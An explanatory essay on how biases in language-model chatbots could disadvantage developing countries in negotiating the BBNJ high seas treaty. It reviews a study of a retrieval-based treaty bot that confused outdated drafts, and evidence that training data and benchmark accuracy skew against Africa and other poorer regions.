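# How language-model bias can disadvantage developing countries in treaty negotiations

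## The high seas treaty and the unequal delegations that negotiate it

Some diplomats who negotiate treaties at the United Nations now use chatbots such as ChatGPT to understand legal texts, get background on issues or draft statements. Researchers worry that the answers may serve rich countries better than developing countries, meaning the states that negotiate under that label at the UN, including small island states and the least developed countries. The high seas treaty, a 2023 agreement on marine life in waters that belong to no country, is a good case for examining that worry because developed and developing countries argued over it for almost two decades. Governments are still working out its rules.

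A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind these chatbots, writes answers by predicting what comes next in a text. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard, but on a vastly larger scale, because the model has learned patterns from trillions of words, including most of the public text on the internet. The model's developers also give special emphasis to examples of conversations and instructions, which is why it replies to a request instead of merely continuing it. An LLM can write fluently about almost any article of a treaty, but what it writes may be wrong, or may cover one side's case accurately and include little about the other's.

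Bias, or skew, here means a systematic difference in how fully, accurately or favourably a model's answers treat one group of states compared with another. Getting the date of a session wrong is an error, but such errors may affect all states equally. Bias can occur even when every sentence is true. For example, an official might ask for the main arguments over a disputed article and get a long account of the European Union's reasoning, but only one line on the African Group's demand, without its grounds. If this keeps happening to the same side over many questions, the model is biased. One poor answer about a developing country's position proves little until it is compared with the answer to a matching question about a rich country. The groups being compared also need to be chosen with care, because developing countries' interests often differ, and a skew against Pacific islands need not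 affect China.

The central question is whether such a tool gives better help with some states' positions than with others'. How much this would matter depends on what the states are negotiating over and how much help each delegation already has.

### What the treaty covers and how it came about

Diplomats call the treaty the BBNJ Agreement, after "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction". It falls under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives coastal states rights over marine resources out to 200 nautical miles. Nearly two-thirds of the ocean lies beyond that limit, where a patchwork of bodies regulates fishing, mining and shipping.

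The Agreement has four parts, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026). One covers marine genetic resources, which are materials from marine organisms that carry genes of actual or potential value, for example for medicines. Another lets countries propose protected areas in international waters. A third, on environmental impact assessment, requires a party to study the likely effects of an activity before going ahead with it if the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harm in those waters. The fourth covers capacity-building and the transfer of marine technology, mainly to help developing countries take part.

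The talks began in 2004, when the UN General Assembly set up a working group. The *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes what followed. In 2011 the working group combined the four subjects into a "package", and states later agreed to settle them together. A treaty conference opened in September 2018. Because of the pandemic, delegates worked on an online platform from 2020 to early 2022. When they returned to New York that March, each delegation could have only two people in the room. The August 2022 session broke off without agreement, and the unresolved points included how to share money from genetic resources. In March 2023, at the session that finished the text, the conference president held more than 36 hours of closed-door consultations on the last articles. Governments adopted the Agreement by consensus that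 June.

### The dispute over genetic resources

Benefit-sharing, the duty to share money, data, samples or technology gained from marine genetic resources, divided the two sides more than most other subjects. The sums at stake are hard to judge. *Use of genetic resources and biotechnology*, a chapter by Blasiak, Rabone and colleagues in the UN's third World Ocean Assessment, puts the combined revenue of five marine-derived drugs at more than $1 billion a year. But it counts only 15 to 20 approved drugs from marine sources in all, and most of the deep sea remains unexplored.

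The disagreement over money reflected two competing principles. The freedom of the seas allows anyone with a ship and a laboratory to collect a sponge or a microbe from the high seas and keep any gains from it. Under the principle of the common heritage of humankind, resources belong to everyone, and whoever profits from them owes the others a share. The law of the sea already applies this second principle to minerals on the deep seabed. Developing countries, African states prominent among them, wanted it to govern genetic resources too.

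Richer and poorer states emphasized different issues in their official statements. *Negotiating the Use of Biodiversity in Marine Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* analyzes word frequencies in 115 statements from a preparatory meeting in 2016. Least developed countries were more than five times as likely to use the phrase "common heritage of mankind" as members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. OECD members were nearly twice as likely as the least developed countries and small islands to warn against undermining existing agreements. They also talked more about protected areas and impact assessments, while the poorest states and the islands talked most about genetic resources. However, the Caribbean Community, a negotiating bloc of developing countries that coordinate and often speak jointly, clustered with the United States and the EU in its attention to protected areas and impact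 assessments. Word counts are only a rough guide to priorities, and in 2016 delegates did not yet have a draft treaty to react to.

The final text established a duty to share benefits with developing countries but left much of the detail for later. As Blasiak and colleagues describe the process, the responsible state must ensure that a shared information platform, the clearing-house mechanism, is notified six months before an expedition collects samples, or as early as possible. The platform then issues a batch identifier that stays with the material through research and into any product. Later notices must cover publications, patents and sales. Samples and genetic data must go into public repositories within three years of the start of their use. Monetary benefits must pass through the treaty's financial mechanism, but the treaty leaves the parties to decide how payment will work.

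People disagree about whether this is a victory for developing countries. Ziegler and colleagues note that critics have routinely called the Agreement a neocolonial instrument that serves wealthy centres of power, and they think diplomats from many developing countries would deny that it really gives priority to benefit-sharing. The Cali Fund, a voluntary scheme under a separate biodiversity treaty, gives those diplomats some reason for doubt. It collects payments from companies that use genetic data, and had received US$6,000 from two companies since February 2025, according to *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute.

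### Rules still in the making

The Agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement enters into force*, 2026). The hundredth party joined in September (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026), and there are now 108.

Those parties will hold the first meeting of the treaty's decision-making body, the Conference of the Parties (COP1), in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. A preparatory commission met three times to prepare decisions for COP1 but finished only some of them. It agreed on how to start the clearing-house mechanism and a special fund for developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the commission left disputed wording, in square brackets, in the rules of procedure, the financial rules and the terms of reference for the subsidiary bodies, the expert committees that will do much of the work under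 the treaty. At COP1, the parties must also choose Belgium, Chile or China as the seat of the secretariat.

Procedures like these can decide who has influence for decades. The Institute for Security Studies points to the World Trade Organization's "Green Room", where a few major economies informally negotiated key texts and then presented them to everyone else. African ministers protested in 1999 and refused to join the consensus, and the Seattle talks collapsed. Voting thresholds matter in a similar way under the high seas treaty. If consensus fails, choosing the secretariat requires a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, and adopting rules on benefit-sharing requires three-quarters. African countries made up 22 of the 104 parties in late October, or 21%, slightly less than the share they would need to block a benefit-sharing rule by themselves.

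Only parties can vote, and a state must deposit its ratification by 12 December 2026 to be a party when the meeting opens. Nigeria did so in late November. Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, reports that South Africa, which signed in June 2025 and has long experience in maritime affairs, will very likely miss the deadline.

### Who is in the room, and for how long

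States are formally equal in treaty talks, but Klock and Castro (2022) explain that the size of a delegation still makes a large difference because a bigger one brings more legal, scientific and diplomatic expertise, can attend several meetings at once, and copes better with weeks of sessions that run late into the night. A delegation of two has to miss some meetings when more than two are held at the same time.

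*Negotiating the Use of Biodiversity in Marine Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* gives attendance figures for the high seas talks, drawn from the participant lists of 14 regional and global meetings between 2012 and 2016. The last column shows the share of countries that had at least one person at all four of the most recent UN-level meetings in that period. The groups overlap, since many island states and least developed countries also belong to the Group of 77 and China, the large coalition of developing countries at the UN.

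| Group | Attended at least one meeting | Attended five or more | Same delegate at all four UN meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 94% | 45% | 42.9% |
| Group of 77 and China | 75% | about 12% | 10.4% |
| Small island developing states | 52% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Least developed countries | 63% | none | 4.2% |

The last column, perhaps the most important, shows that about four of the 52 island states and two of the 48 least developed countries had a delegate who attended all four meetings. The rest had no one who had been present throughout and could remember what other delegations had conceded at earlier meetings. Some of the gap in attendance could reflect regional meetings to which not every state was invited, but island states and least developed countries still attended less than chance would predict in a statistical model that allowed for this.

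Ziegler and colleagues describe the same problem from their own experience, without giving figures. Under-resourced governments often rotate officials between assignments, so newcomers must take up an unfamiliar, highly technical subject at short notice, often opposite specialists from richer states.

The attendance data end before the treaty conference began, so they do not show who attended while states wrote the text. Small states also negotiate as blocs, so a country's absence does not always mean its position goes unrepresented. When a Caribbean Community member speaks in these talks, it almost always speaks for 14 countries. But a bloc still needs people to work out the common position and follow each strand of the talks.

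Some of the current bargaining is about the inequality between delegations. The last preparatory session, in March and April 2026, ran no more than two meetings in parallel. One of its chairs presented the organisation of work as a matter of transparency and inclusion. IDDRI (2026), a Paris policy institute, attributed the limit to the UN's budget crisis and warned that it could slow the drafting. UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) describes a voluntary trust fund that helps representatives of developing countries attend. Online meetings would cost less, but South Centre (2025), a research body of developing countries, records Iran and many others objecting that technical, organisational and cybersecurity problems would put them at a further disadvantage. The African Group and the Pacific islands have asked for guaranteed seats on the new bodies. Micronesia's delegate explained in Island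 Times' *Palau and Pacific islands push for equity funding* that when many big countries have an interest, "then we tend to lose out."

### Who holds the knowledge

A small delegation can compensate with good advisers at home, but the gap in advisers is even wider than the gap in delegation size. The same attendance study collected 59 journal articles on the high seas negotiations and found that researchers in OECD countries accounted for 98% of the authorship, compared with 79% for marine science and policy articles in general. None of the 59 articles had an author who worked in a small island state or a least developed country. The sample is small and old, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

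Patents follow a similar pattern. Robert Blasiak and Colette Wabnitz found, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, that patent holders in ten countries, led by Germany, the United States and Japan, controlled 98% of patented marine gene sequences, and that 165 countries had none. A more recent database holds 4,779 patent filings that refer to genes from 1,639 marine species. Three companies, BASF, IFF and DuPont, account for sequences from more than half of those species. Although these counts cover marine life in general and don't show how much came from the high seas, they indicate who is equipped to patent marine genes, and therefore who would pay and who would receive payment under a strict benefit-sharing rule.

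Blasiak and colleagues trace the inequality to a shortage of research ships, equipment and expertise in molecular biology. Some centres in poorer countries have that expertise but struggle to keep trained staff. Partnerships can help poorer countries obtain patents. Kiribati obtained its first, on deep-sea bacteria, with American researchers whose institutions paid the fees, while the Kiribati government kept majority ownership. The patent has earned no money so far.

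### What is known of delegates' use of LLMs

An official with three files and a statement due in the morning has an obvious reason to want a tool that drafts in seconds, but there is much less evidence of actual use than of need. Several of Ziegler's co-authors saw state representatives and delegates at the UN using ChatGPT to draft interventions, statements, submissions and biographies, to answer background questions, and in some cases to produce whole presentations. There is little reason to doubt these first-hand accounts, but they do not say how many delegates used it or which countries they represented. Ziegler and colleagues add that some governments had already written policies on ChatGPT for their officials, which suggests that use had spread beyond a few enthusiasts.

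The closest evidence on how many national delegates write with large language models (LLMs) comes from UN press releases, which are written by the UN's own country teams. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examines 15,919 of these releases from January 2019 to September 2024. It fits a statistical model to releases from 2019, well before ChatGPT existed, and applies it to samples of up to 2,000 releases per quarter from 2022 onwards to track the growth of LLM-assisted writing. The paper does the same for job advertisements, corporate press releases and consumer complaints, and describes a rising trend. A rise among UN country teams makes it more plausible that national delegates have also taken up LLMs, but it doesn't show how many have or whether the smallest delegations rely on them most.

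Ziegler and colleagues expected LLMs to be especially useful to overstretched officials in developing countries. They built an LLM-based tool to find out how it would handle the treaty.

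## How a treaty chatbot produces an answer

The BBNJ Question-Answering Bot is a web page where users type a question. It runs on GPT-3.5, the model that most people were using through ChatGPT in 2023. The model's training data ended in September 2021, about eighteen months before states settled the treaty's text, so it could not have included the final articles. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. This was the most common way to connect a chatbot to documents at the time, and they expected their findings to apply to other policy tools with the same design.

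### From documents to passages

The collection covers the fifth and last session of the treaty conference, which met in August 2022 and resumed in February 2023. It contains the finished Agreement, the session's earlier drafts, delegates' proposals and statements, the results of small-group work, the president's statement on the suspension of the talks, and reports from Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Some of these documents are very rough, such as the United Nations' *Small group definitions EIA and cumulative impacts*, which contains proposed definitions with the undecided words still in square brackets. The collection leaves out the four earlier sessions and the years of preparatory talks, so the bot had little information about how a country's position had changed over time.

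A program called Science Parse extracted the paragraphs from the PDF files and kept the headings where it could. The team then divided the text into passages of about one paragraph each. Developers measure passages in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. UN documents are awkward to divide because they have many very short sections and bulleted lists, which the software broke into fragments. The team therefore kept any section of under 200 tokens (about 150 words) whole, and joined neighbouring fragments until a passage had at least 100 tokens (about 75 words).

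### Matching a question to passages

A search for exact words would miss a paragraph about "payments" when the user asks about "money". The bot searches by meaning instead. A second model from OpenAI, an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The program then ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and each passage's vector *p*:

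cos θ = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, and dividing by it means only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose each vector had just two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns money and the second for how much it concerns committees. A question about which committee advises on payments might be (4, 3), which has length 5. A passage on payment rates that mentions the committee might be (12, 5), which has length 13. Its score is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13), or about 0.97. A passage on how committees elect their chairs might be (0, 2), which has length 2. Its score is 6 / (5 × 2), or 0.6, so it ranks lower. Real vectors have more than a thousand numbers, and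 none has a meaning as clear as "money".

The score measures how close two texts are in subject and phrasing, not whether a passage is binding law, an abandoned draft or one delegation's wish. This is a serious weakness for treaty documents because negotiators repeatedly rewrite the same article, changing a few words each time. The fifth session began with the United Nations' *Further revised draft text of an agreement* (2022), which came out in June. The United Nations then issued its *Refreshed draft text of an agreement* (2022) on 21 August, another version five days later, and its *Further refreshed draft text of an agreement* (2022) in December. In March 2023 the United Nations (2023) circulated the draft that delegates had just agreed, with editors' corrections and renumbered articles. Even the delegates did not always agree on which version to use. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2022)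 reported that when the August meeting ended, some states wanted to continue from the latest text, while others preferred the one from 21 August.

### The prompt and the answer

The program places the best-matching passages in the prompt, which is all the text sent to the model, including instructions the user may not see. GPT-3.5 could take in at most 4,097 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. The instructions, passages, question and answer had to share that space, so the team allowed up to 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, for the passages, enough for perhaps 15 to 30 of them. The December draft alone is 52 pages long, so each answer drew on a small fraction of the record.

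The prompt template tells the model that it is a helpful policy analyst, presents the passages with their titles and headings, and asks it to answer from them. It also warns that there are several drafts, and tells the model to assume that the question is about the final one unless the user specifies otherwise. (The template gets the treaty's name slightly wrong, with "Borders" in place of "Jurisdiction", though nothing suggests that this affected the answers.)

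GPT-3.5 then writes the answer one token at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40% will pick them in those proportions. The published answers were generated at 0.3, which shifts the odds to about 79% and 21%. A low temperature makes both correct and incorrect answers more repeatable.

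Users can read the passages behind an answer. They can also choose which sources to include, although Ziegler and colleagues left all of them selected for the answers they published.

### Where the bot did well

The bot did best on questions with a definite answer in the text. It correctly answered that the treaty covers digital sequence information, meaning genetic data stored on a computer. When plain ChatGPT was asked the same question, it discussed other agreements and recommended looking for newer information. The bot also gave usable accounts of how states create a protected area on the high seas and carry out an environmental impact assessment. Ziegler and colleagues rate both accounts as strong.

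Both answers omit steps that a delegate would need to know about. The answer on protected areas covers the proposal, the consultation and the decision by the Conference of the Parties. It leaves out the Scientific and Technical Body, the expert committee that reviews a proposal when it arrives and assesses it again after consultation. It also leaves out the vote by three-quarters majority if consensus fails. The answer on impact assessment lists screening, scoping, the study, the report and then a review by the same committee. Under the adopted treaty, that committee may comment on a draft report, but the state responsible for the activity decides whether it can go ahead. The answer omits this decision. An official could use either answer as an introduction, but would still have to read the treaty's articles before drafting a law.

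One answer explains how states will share money from genetic resources. Ziegler and colleagues call it correct and fairly strong, and most of it is. It mentions the special fund, the role of the Conference of the Parties and the three-quarters vote. But it also lists "royalties", a word that appears in brackets in the December draft and that negotiators later replaced with payments such as a percentage of sales revenue. The practical difference may be small, since a percentage of sales is much like a royalty. The answer also omits the only payment whose rate the treaty sets. Until the parties agree on a permanent scheme, developed countries must pay into the fund each year an amount equal to half their assessed contribution to the treaty's budget.

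### Errors from old drafts

Apart from bias, the bot's main weakness seems to be that it mixes up versions of the treaty. The word "royalties" is a small sign of this. Ziegler and colleagues identify the problem in one answer, and comparing the bot's other answers with the drafts suggests that it affected at least three more.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted treaty | Bot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
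| Definition of cumulative impacts | Two alternatives, A and B | A single definition | Presents both alternatives as current |
| Size of the benefit-sharing committee | No number | 15 members | Number "not specified" |
| Ways of sharing money | Milestone payments and royalties, in brackets | Milestone payments, a share of sales revenue, a periodic fee | Combines the two lists |
| Ban on claiming sovereignty over genetic resources | Article 9, paragraph 4 | Article 11, paragraph 4 | "Article 4" |

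The clearest case is "cumulative impacts", a term that affects how much a state must study before it approves an activity at sea. The bot said the Agreement offers several options for defining the term, and gave two. Both match the June 2022 draft almost word for word and were still in the draft of 21 August. By December, negotiators had merged them into one definition with a few words left to settle. The adopted text covers the combined and incremental impacts of different activities, including past, present and reasonably foreseeable ones, together with the consequences of climate change and ocean acidification. An official who trusted the bot would have had the wrong definition and thought it was still undecided.

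The prompt had told the model to assume the final draft, but that instruction was not enough. The way Ziegler and colleagues divided the documents may have contributed, although they don't discuss this. The final definition is about 40 words, too short to form a passage under their rules, so the program would have joined it to a neighbouring definition on another subject. The two old options total nearly 100 words and could have formed a passage entirely about cumulative impacts. Such a passage would tend to score higher in the search than one only half on the subject.

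The committee error happened at a different stage. The access and benefit-sharing committee will advise on who pays and who receives, so its size matters to the developing countries that want guaranteed seats. Article 15 sets it at fifteen members. Ziegler and colleagues checked the passages and found that the search had supplied the right one, but they could not explain why the model missed the number. The December draft is a likely explanation. It describes the committee's membership without giving a number, in nearly the same words as the bot's answer, and calls the body a "mechanism", as the bot does at one point. If the search supplied both versions, the model may have followed the older one.

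Not every mistake came from a draft. When a user asked whether the Agreement applies to warships, the bot began with "Yes" and then explained, correctly, that it does not. Another answer is less clearly wrong. Asked how the Agreement balances the conservation of single species against biodiversity, the bot rambled and concluded that the treaty aims for a balance. Ziegler and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning because the treaty prioritises biodiversity, as its name suggests, though they acknowledge that the question required a value judgement. But the bot was right that the text is unclear on this point, since the treaty contains no rule for weighing one against the other.

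### The common heritage question

The most serious of these mistakes concerns the principle that developing countries had fought for. When asked whether marine genetic resources are the common heritage of mankind, the bot answered yes and cited Articles 4 and 5 of the draft. Ziegler and colleagues say this is wrong because the Agreement "did not go that far", and point out that Article 4 is unrelated to the question. They suspect that the model didn't connect the phrase with a specific legal principle and relied on similar wording, such as "benefit of all humanity".

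The wording that the bot cited exists, but in a different place. In the March 2023 text, Article 11 bars states from claiming sovereignty over genetic resources and requires activities with them to benefit all humanity. Before the editors renumbered the articles, these provisions were paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 9. The bot probably confused paragraph numbers with article numbers, which can easily happen if a paragraph reaches the model without its article heading.

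The correction by Ziegler and colleagues is accurate, but it leaves out an important part of the treaty. Article 7 lists the principles that must guide the parties. One is the common heritage of humankind, "which is set out in the Convention" (the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea). The next is the freedom of marine scientific research and the other freedoms of the high seas. In all three of the 2022 drafts described above, common heritage was in square brackets and the list did not mention these freedoms. By March 2023, the brackets were gone and the text included both the reference to the Convention and the item on freedoms. This looks like a compromise in which each side got its principle into the treaty.

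Lawyers can argue about what Article 7 means for genetic resources. A state that opposes a wider reading could argue that the words "set out in the Convention" limit the common heritage principle to minerals on the deep seabed, where the Convention already applies it. A developing country could answer by pointing to the principle's basic elements. *The principle of common heritage of humankind and the BBNJ agreement* (Scovazzi, 2025) lists these as a ban on national appropriation, peaceful use, benefit for humankind with special attention to developing countries, and an international organisation to run the system. Article 11 applies the first three to genetic resources, but the treaty has no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority, which manages deep-seabed mining.

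Other legal writers also treat the question as open. Rometius and Wang (2025), in *Unlocking the global commons*, list the tension between high-seas freedom and common heritage among the treaty's main limitations. A legal analysis on the website of SPREP, the Pacific islands' regional environment programme, describes the standing of these two principles as the treaty's greatest ambiguity, one that affects genetic resources most. A good answer would have explained that the treaty names common heritage as a guiding principle, does not expressly apply it to genetic resources, and leaves states to argue over the consequences. A delegate who repeated the bot's "yes" in a meeting could be embarrassed, but a developing country's delegate who accepted a plain "no" would give up one of the country's better arguments.

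### When an error becomes bias

None of these mistakes shows that the bot favours rich countries. The old definition of cumulative impacts and the missing committee number don't clearly help either side. The answer on common heritage exaggerates what developing countries won. Old drafts could also make the treaty's payments to developing countries look more generous than they are. For example, a bot could quote as law the initial payment of 2% of sales, which is a bracketed proposal in the December draft and does not appear in the adopted treaty.

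An error of this kind would become bias if it affected one side more often. Suppose the bot were asked 50 questions about proposals from the European Union and 50 matching questions about proposals from Pacific islands. If it missed a key point in five answers from each set, it would be unreliable but not biased. If it missed a key point in five answers from one set and 15 from the other, that would suggest bias, whatever the technical cause. Retrieval could produce such a gap if one group had fewer documents in the collection, or if the search matched the wording of its statements less well. The published answers are not enough to determine whether retrieval had this effect.

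Ziegler and colleagues classify three other examples as biased. They blame the model's training for an answer that overstated the place of equity in the treaty, the official documents for a set of answers on whether the treaty prioritises benefit-sharing, and the phrasing of the question for opposite answers to two wordings of a question about impact assessment.

### How much the study can support

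The evidence consists of 15 answers from the bot, arranged in 12 numbered examples. Ziegler and colleagues selected these from a larger set of conversations and analysed them qualitatively, with a written comment on each. They were looking for ways in which the bot might favour the perspectives of rich countries. This is a sensible way to explore a new problem, but the share of biased answers in the paper cannot be used to estimate the share a delegate would meet in practice. They say that measuring how often biases occur was outside the scope of the work.

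The paper also has no question about the European Union or the United States to match the detailed one the bot received about the Pacific islands' suggestions on benefit-sharing. A vague or overly cheerful answer may therefore just be the way GPT-3.5 writes about everyone. The paper prints only one answer to each question, although the temperature setting allows answers to vary between attempts. The bot might have answered the committee question correctly on a second try.

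Ziegler and colleagues could see which passages the search had supplied, but not how GPT-3.5 used them or what was in its training data, so their explanations of its answers are uncertain. They describe their commentary as "somewhat speculative by necessity". Still, one example in the study shows that a tool of this design can present an abandoned definition as current law, even when it has the right documents and is told to use the final draft.

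They also tried newer models available when they wrote the paper, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window, and found them somewhat less prone to error but considerably more expensive. They report that the problems and biases persisted. Their account deserves some weight because they knew the bot and the treaty well, but they published no GPT-4 answers or counts to support it.

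### What has changed since 2023

The context limit that shaped the bot's design has largely disappeared. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model with a context window of up to a million tokens, about 240 times that of the GPT-3.5 version in the bot. A window that size can hold the entire treaty many times over, so a tool can give the model every article instead of searching for passages. This would prevent errors in which the search fails to find the right paragraph. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the committee error, because the right paragraph was already in the prompt. A long window can also hold all the old drafts, but the model still has to work out which version counts.

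Many newer tools also let the model search more than once. The bot ran a single search with the user's question and had to answer from the results. A model that controls its own searches can check the results and, if two definitions have different dates, look up the adopted text. Ziegler and colleagues described an early form of this, in which a model could use other programs to look things up as it worked. They guessed that such tools would produce similar equity problems but might allow different ways of reducing them.

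Current models also read far better than GPT-3.5. One given only the adopted treaty would very probably get the committee's size and the definition of cumulative impacts right. Part of this improvement was available even in 2023, since users could have switched off the old drafts on the bot's own page. The common heritage question is harder because a good answer requires knowledge of a legal dispute as well as the text. Better search also can't retrieve an objection that a delegation never put in writing. Ziegler and colleagues saw little reason to expect improved models to greatly change the biases they described, a prediction that is more plausible for biases caused by gaps in the record than for those caused by misreading it.

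No one appears to have published a repeat of the study on current models. *ChatBBNJ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate question-answering system for the same treaty, but a different system can't show whether the original bot's faults have gone away. Repeating the study would be fairly easy because the original paper includes the questions, the bot's answers and the prompt template, and the UN has put the treaty and its drafts online.

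## What training teaches a model about countries

Ziegler and colleagues blame some of the bot's faults on GPT-3.5, the model it runs on. Such a model is trained in two stages, and either could lead it to treat countries unequally. During pre-training, it learns to predict text from a vast collection. If people in rich countries wrote most of that text, the model has less to draw on for questions about Kiribati or Chad. During post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, and this may change which countries the answers favour.

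An official would encounter gaps left by pre-training as missing or invented facts, but a preference acquired in post-training could appear in an answer whose facts are all correct. For example, the model might habitually present one side's demands as reasonable and the other's as obstacles.

### Whose text goes into training

OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that makers of later commercial models have also kept the composition of theirs secret. Researchers therefore study public collections that probably supply much of this data. The largest is probably Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), English made up 42% of a late 2025 release, and Russian, the next most common language, made up 6.5%. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of the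 sites whose language it could identify.

These language figures are a poor guide to how much text comes from developing countries, since India, Nigeria and most Pacific islands also publish official documents in English. Common Crawl gives a rough breakdown by region, based on web address endings such as ".ng" for Nigeria.

| Region or address ending | Share of pages, 2020 | Share of pages, early 2026 |
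|---|---|---|
| Europe | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Asia | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| South America | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| North America | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Oceania | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Africa | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| .com and .net (no region) | 48.7% | 45.0% |
| Other endings | 9.9% | 9.8% |

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but 0.6% of these pages. Australian addresses ending in ".au" alone account for 0.9%. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because almost half of the pages have addresses that don't reveal a region. Many African newspapers use ".com". Most American companies do too, which is why North America's share looks so low. Pacific islands are especially hard to count this way because foreign companies buy addresses ending in ".tv" (Tuvalu) and ".fm" (Micronesia) for video and radio sites.

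An older estimate, cited in *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work*, classified content by server location. In a filtered version of Common Crawl, 51.3% of the content came from servers in the United States, and India was second with 3.4%. Server location is an imperfect guide to where content originates, since a ministry in Samoa may well rent space on an American server. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America averaged less than 0.2%, with no sign of improvement. All of these measures are crude, but each shows some developing regions with a very small share.

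Ziegler and colleagues argue that the imbalance is probably worse for the ocean, because marine data are expensive to collect and institutions in rich countries produce most of them. They give no figures. Researchers from OECD countries dominate the articles on the high seas talks, which supports the argument, but nobody has measured how much ocean science any model was trained on.

A study of an early version of ChatGPT shows how such an imbalance might appear in answers about the environment. Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked it 30 questions about restoring damaged ecosystems, 1,000 times each. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* reports that more than two-thirds of the answers relied on the expertise of male academics at American universities. The answers mentioned restoration in 145 countries,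 but low- and lower-middle-income countries supplied 7% of the evidence, and Indigenous and community projects supplied 2%. The answers had large gaps for some regions, including Polynesia and Melanesia.

The study dates from 2024 and mostly concerns land. Trees made up almost 92% of the plants that ChatGPT mentioned. ChatGPT couldn't look up which documents had shaped its answer, so the results show which experts it named but not what it had learned from. Its choice of experts may have matched the published literature, but that would still be a problem for an official in Fiji who wanted to know what had worked on nearby islands.

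### How accuracy varies between countries

Models trained on unequal data answer factual questions less accurately about Nigeria than about the United Kingdom or the United States. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the three countries with 100 questions about population and health, such as a country's fertility rate. Nigerian statistics experts and native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote the questions, and the team checked the models' answers against official statistics. In English, the models averaged 50% on the United States, 49% on the United Kingdom and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the two rich countries and no more than 29% on Nigeria.

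The amount of text about a country can't be the whole explanation. There is far more text online about the United States than about the United Kingdom, but the models did equally well on both. Afolabi and colleagues think the form of the information matters. Nigeria's figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training collections are mostly ordinary prose. British and American statistics come in tables too, but journalists and researchers presumably repeat them in prose much more often.

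The team also tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. It got 98% of the questions on politics right and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of those on statistics. The political and cultural questions were about prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. A small state's position on one article of a treaty is probably more like a statistic, since it may appear only in a submission that few people have discussed. This is a guess, because the test had no questions about negotiations. The Nigerian result also depends heavily on one 2024 health survey, which supplied 81 of the 100 answers.

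Other tests show smaller or less regular gaps. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on distances, borders and locations in 201 countries and territories, grouped by World Bank income category. Eight of the nine models were more accurate on high-income than on low-income regions, but by less than six percentage points. When the researchers supplied all the facts needed for each answer, accuracy rose, and all nine models then did worst on low-income regions. The facts supplied for rich regions were more extensive, which may be part of the reason. With these facts supplied, eight of the nine models did best on a middle-income group, so accuracy did not rise steadily with wealth.

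As expected, several studies found that models did worse on poorer countries. All the models in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) checked statements from the Global North, a common label for richer countries, more accurately than statements from the Global South. *BRoverbs* (2025) describes an earlier test, WorldBench, in which models made more errors about the World Bank statistics of poorer countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), researchers prompted a Meta model to write misinformation about every country. It complied more often for countries with a lower score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, but even for the United States it complied about 66% of the time.

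In other studies, wealth explains much less. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) finds that models predict public views better in richer countries, but income per person accounts for only 11% to 27% of the variation in their errors. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) also finds smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between situations. In *ListQA* (2026), which uses questions drawn from Wikipedia, models did worst on Africa and Asia but were among their best on South America, even though South America has only a third of Asia's share of Common Crawl pages.

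Africa fares badly in most of these comparisons, and the evidence that models know less about it is fairly strong. The same claim is harder to make about developing countries in general, a group that includes both Brazil and Tuvalu. Grouping countries by income or continent also reveals little about small island states, because some, such as Palau, are fairly rich by World Bank standards but have very little written about them.

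### The bot's answer on equity

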